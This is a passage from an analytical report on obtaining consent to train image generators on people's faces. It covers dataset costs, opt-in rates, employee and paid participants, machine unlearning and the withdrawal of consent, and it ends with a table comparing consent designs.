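Sony also excluded residents of Illinois, Texas, California and Washington, presumably because of those states' laws on biometric or health data. If so, even a company with an unusually thorough consent form preferred not to rely on it under the strictest American rules.

Meta had already built two datasets from videos of paid participants. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, which shows 3,011 people in five American cities and which Meta limited to evaluation. The second shows 5,567 people in seven countries. They can withdraw at any time, and Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) gives an email address for requests.

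The second dataset is more relevant here, because developers may train on its videos as long as they don't use certain labels, such as age and disability. However, Porgali, Albiero and colleagues (2023) write in the summary of *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* that participants agreed to the use of their data "in assessing fairness of AI models", which does not obviously include training. The consent form may have been broader than the summary, but Xiang and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers gave no details of how they obtained consent.

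### What a million people would cost

Sony paid its vendors about $308,500 for the pictures, or $10.75 for each one delivered. It kept only 36 per cent of them, so the vendor cost was about $30 per published picture and $156 per person shown. Sony spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Neither total includes the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

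If vendors charge the same prices, people send in as many pictures, and the same share fails the checks, the total cost of scaling this up depends mainly on whether the other $450,000 is a one-off cost or grows with the number of people. Another approach would be to invite people to a studio. CrowdGen's *Earn $200 by training AI avatars onsite in Fremont, CA* offers $50 an hour for sessions of four to six hours, and Meta pays the same rate for a similar project in Pittsburgh, according to UploadVR's *Meta 'Project Warhol' Pays Participants $50/Hour To Train Codec Avatars*.

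| Basis for the estimate | Cost per person | Cost for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| FHIBE, with the $450,000 as a one-off cost | About $156 | About $156 million |
| FHIBE, with the $450,000 growing in proportion | About $383 | About $383 million |
| Studio sessions, participants' pay only | $200 to $300 | $200 million to $300 million |

At FHIBE's rate, a million people would supply about 5.2 million pictures. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator trained on billions of captioned pictures, about 13 per cent of them in a category for people. In a dataset of one billion, that share would be 130 million pictures. Collecting that many by Sony's method would take about 25 million participants and nearly $4 billion, even if the other costs stayed fixed.

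These figures are probably too high for a photo service. FHIBE's participants had to describe their ancestry, clothing, pose and surroundings, and annotators outlined their bodies in detail. A generator doesn't need this information. Xiang and colleagues mention a dataset of ordinary objects that cost $1.08 a picture. Ruth's service also already has her pictures. If it paid a million people $10 each and spent $5 checking each release, the total would be $15 million.

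Sony's costs show why companies prefer click-through terms. Photobucket's chief executive told Reuters in 2024 that he had discussed prices of 5 cents to $1 a photo. At $30, a picture with a signed release costs at least 30 times as much.

### Do generators need so many real faces?

Developers have built usable generators with much less data. Freepik, a Spanish stock-image company, trained F Lite on about 80 million licensed pictures. Freepik's *F Lite* puts the usual number at a billion or more. PetaPixel's *Freepik’s AI Image Generator Was Not Trained on Stolen Images* (2025) lists Adobe, Getty Images and Shutterstock among other companies with models trained on licensed pictures. ETCentric's *Freepik Introduces a Responsibly Trained AI Image Generator* reports that Freepik doesn't claim to match the best generators, and Freepik's *F Lite Model Card* warns of malformed images.

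Better selection can partly make up for having fewer pictures. *MONET* (2026) compares a model trained on a carefully filtered open dataset with an otherwise identical model trained on 103.8 million random pictures from the same source. The model trained on filtered data did better on all three measures. *oboro* (2025) reports quality comparable to that of competing models using one-fiftieth as many pictures, all cleared for copyright.

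A model may need fewer examples to learn faces than to learn images in general. NVIDIA's StyleGAN learned to generate convincing portraits from 70,000 photographs in 2018, and in the experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, 100,000 were enough for two models to learn nearly the same faces. These results suggest that a general image generator could learn faces from a few million pictures with releases, and learn landscapes, furniture and food from pictures that show nobody. They do not show that 100,000 pictures of people would be enough for such a generator, because a portrait is much simpler than a photograph of a wedding.

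Stock photo libraries usually have signed releases from recognisable people in their images as well as copyright licences, but someone who agreed in 2012 to appear in advertisements had no reason to think about image generators.

Using synthetic faces doesn't usually remove the need for consent, because the generator that makes them has usually learned from real people. The Qwen team excluded AI-generated pictures because of distortions and biases. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) describes a training set of 220 million samples, 98 per cent of them real pictures. A more promising method starts with people who have agreed. In 2021, Microsoft researchers built a 3D face model from scans of about 500 people and used it to render 100,000 artificial pictures. Programs trained on these could find facial features about as well as programs trained on real photographs. This doesn't show that the method would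 work for generating realistic faces, which is harder, but 500 releases are much easier to get than a million.

### How many people say yes?

AI companies have published little about how many users accept training when asked separately. The nearest large-scale comparison is the prompt Apple introduced in April 2021, which apps must show before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, describe this change as a shift from opt-out to opt-in.

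Estimates of how many people accept vary widely. The analytics company Adjust put the rate at 16 per cent in May 2021 and 25 per cent in its 2022 report, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. More recent figures from another company, AppsFlyer, are just under 51 per cent for France and 47 per cent for Germany, IT Brief UK reports.

Some of that difference may come from whom the companies count. iPhone users can block all tracking requests in advance. If 40 per cent did so and half of the others accepted, the opt-in rate would be 50 per cent among those asked but 30 per cent among all users. The rate has also risen over time, and Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* attributes this partly to better prompt design and messaging. That may mean the explanations are clearer, or that companies have become better at getting people to press "Allow".

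A much smaller study is closer to face training. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, recorded 32 people in debates for a dataset on emotion. All of them had agreed to take part, but 11 refused when asked separately for permission to release the footage, which showed participants' faces, according to *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (2020). One study of 32 people can't establish a rate of refusal, but it shows that a company could be wrong about many people if it inferred permission for one use from their agreement to another.

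A company with a huge archive would have plenty of pictures even at a low opt-in rate. If 1 per cent of Photobucket's 13 billion pictures had permission from everyone in them, it would have 130 million, more than Freepik used. At the same rate, a start-up with a million pictures would have 10,000. An opt-in rule might therefore favour companies that are already large, which is a drawback.

The people who agree will also differ from those who don't. In FHIBE, 44.7 per cent of the pictures come from Africa and 4.4 per cent from Europe, roughly the reverse of datasets taken from the web, and older people are underrepresented. The pictures are less varied than those in web datasets, with people more often near the centre and close to the camera.

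A developer can correct some of this by repeating pictures of underrepresented people more often in training. But models are most likely to memorise repeated pictures, so this would raise the risk of the model reproducing photographs of the few older people who agreed. Recruiting more of them would be fairer. Sony's vendors offered higher pay to groups that were hard to recruit, but Xiang and colleagues suspect that this also attracted people who sent in pictures of somebody else.

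### Employers and poor participants

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had collected data for Ani, an animated chatbot companion. A company lawyer told staff at an April meeting that xAI would need their biometric data to train avatars, according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*. Employees reportedly signed a form giving xAI a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free license" to their likenesses, and several asked whether they could change their minds.

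Particle.news's *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train 'Ani'* adds that a later notice called making recordings a job requirement. xAI denies forcing anyone.

If the account is accurate, a lawyer explained the plan to these employees in person and they signed a separate form, neither of which Ruth gets. They still may not have consented freely. European regulators generally doubt that employees can refuse an employer without fearing the consequences, so a signature like this would be weak evidence of consent under the GDPR. Illinois's biometric law, by contrast, lets an employer require a written release, which it defines in the employment context as one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". But a perpetual licence is hard to reconcile with the law's three-year limit on keeping biometric data.

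An employer could reduce the pressure to consent at little expense by recruiting outside the company, or by having a third party collect the answers so that managers never learn who refused.

Payment raises a different worry, because someone who badly needs money may accept a risk that a richer person would refuse. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Appen, which recruits people for AI projects, has a minimum rate of $2 an hour in Kenya, where Appen puts the legal minimum at $0.73. In California, people can earn $50 an hour for having their faces recorded.

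That does not make her consent invalid. An offer she is free to refuse gives her one more option, and a rule against paying poor people for their pictures would take that option away while leaving them just as poor. A better objection is that the company may be exploiting her by paying so little for something it values so highly. Higher pay would address that objection but strengthen another, that a large sum may lead people to ignore the risks. FHIBE's median of 12 times the minimum wage would come to almost $9 an hour at the Kenyan rate that Appen cites. I would worry more about underpayment for a photograph, because the risks can be explained in a paragraph.

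Telling people about the training early can matter as much as what they earn. Quartz describes actors who found out only on set that their recordings would help train avatars for Meta. By then they had travelled to the set and given up a day's work, which made it harder to refuse. Sony reviewed its vendors' project pages to make sure people saw the risks before they spent any time on the project.

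### Taking a photograph back out

Suppose Tom signs a release and changes his mind a year later, after the company has trained a model on his pictures. The only fully reliable way to remove their effect on the model is to retrain it without them.

The company can retrain the model from scratch, or from a copy it saved before the program first used one of Tom's pictures. Training a large generator is expensive, so a company would probably deal with requests together when it next trained a model.

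In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less computation. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. If all of Tom's pictures are in one shard, the developer only has to retrain the model trained on that shard. Golatkar and colleagues adapted the idea to image generators in 2023 by combining the noise estimates of separate diffusion models.

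Shards help only while withdrawals are rare. If *r* people withdraw at random and there are *S* shards, the expected number of models to retrain is:

E = S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ʳ)

With 100 shards, 10 withdrawals would affect about 10 models, 100 would affect about 63, and 1,000 would affect practically all of them. If a million people took part and one in a thousand withdrew each month, the company would have to retrain practically all the models every month. Each model also learns from only 1 per cent of the data, which is likely to make it worse.

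Approximate unlearning changes the finished model without retraining it. One well-known method, which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, makes a generator stop drawing something when a user names it. For a film star, the developer adjusts the model so that its noise estimate for her name moves towards this target:

ε_target = ε̂₀ − η(ε̂ₙ − ε̂₀)

Here ε̂₀ is the original model's estimate without a caption, ε̂ₙ is its estimate with her name as the caption, and η sets the strength of the change. The bracketed difference is what her name adds to the picture, and the method moves the model in the opposite direction.

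This often blocks the name without removing what the model learned. In 2023, Pham and colleagues tested seven such methods and recovered the supposedly erased content by finding other inputs that produced it. In *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025), George and colleagues showed that erased content could also return after further training, even on unrelated material. A company that had unlearned the film star might therefore accidentally restore her likeness when it next updated its model.

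These methods mostly don't do what Tom wants. His picnic photograph had no name in its caption, so there is nothing to block, and the model probably couldn't draw him anyway. He wants to undo the small contribution his picture made to the parameters. Someone outside the company would find it almost impossible to check whether this had been done, because random noise in training can make two models trained on identical data differ more than one photograph would. Tom would need the company's training records or an auditor's word.

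Deleting the whole model, as Everalbum had to do and Clarifai says it did, removes a person's contribution for certain. No company will do that for one person, and a company can't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Can consent be valid if nobody can undo it?

People often validly consent to irreversible things, such as having an appendix removed. If Tom knows that training is practically permanent and still agrees to it, it would be disrespectful to tell him that he hasn't consented.

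But people can withdraw consent even when its past effects are irreversible. A blood donor cannot get back what she gave last year, but she can refuse to give any more. Similarly, FHIBE participants can leave the dataset at any time but cannot undo what others have already built with it. European law allows this arrangement, but it rules out the perpetual permission in xAI's reported licence and VSCO's Terms, under which each company could use the same face in every future model.

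Withdrawal is hardest to handle when a finished model stays in use for years. The company can say that training ended long ago and that Tom's withdrawal affects only the next run. But if the model can still reproduce his picture, it arguably still contains his personal data, and the company needs a legal ground to keep using it. If it can't, his remaining complaint is that his picture helped build a product he no longer supports. That complaint is reasonable, but it seems too weak to invalidate his original consent.

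Valid consent therefore requires telling people that training on their face is permanent. That is probably enough for an adult whose picture is one among millions. It is less clearly enough when a model is fine-tuned on a few faces, because each person has much more to lose, or when the person is 18 and may feel differently at 40.

A company could also make consent less permanent. It could wait 30 days between the signature and the first training run, which would barely burden the company and would let people change their minds while deleting their data still keeps it out of the model. It could also promise to retire each model by a fixed date, so that a withdrawal took full effect after, say, two years. Many developers could keep that promise because they replace their models often, but those that publish their models' parameters couldn't retire the copies others have downloaded.

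### What each design would satisfy

The table checks eight ways of getting permission to train an image generator on faces against the four views from the start of the report. In the third column, "yes" assumes that the training passes the balancing test, because no form can make up for training that fails it. The last column is the hardest to satisfy, since even a perfect release does nothing for people who didn't sign it.

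| Design | A click is enough | Only separate, informed opt-in counts | Training may go ahead if people can object | No individual's consent can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap with a training clause | No | No | Not by itself | No |
| Sign-in wrap with a training clause | If the notice is clear | No | Not by itself | No |
| Clickwrap or scrollwrap with a training clause | Yes, for modest clauses | No | Not by itself | No |
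| Advance notice and an easy, unconditional opt-out | No, silence is not a click | No | Yes, for people who receive the notice | No |
| Separate question, but refusing closes the account | Yes | No, refusing costs too much | No, objecting costs too much | No |
| Separate unticked box, with free refusal | Yes | Yes, for the user only | Yes, for the user only | No |
| Signed, paid and perpetual release | Yes | No, she can't withdraw | Not by itself | No |
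| Signed, paid and revocable release from everyone pictured | Yes | Yes, if nobody felt pressed to sign | Yes | Only with limits on what the model may do |
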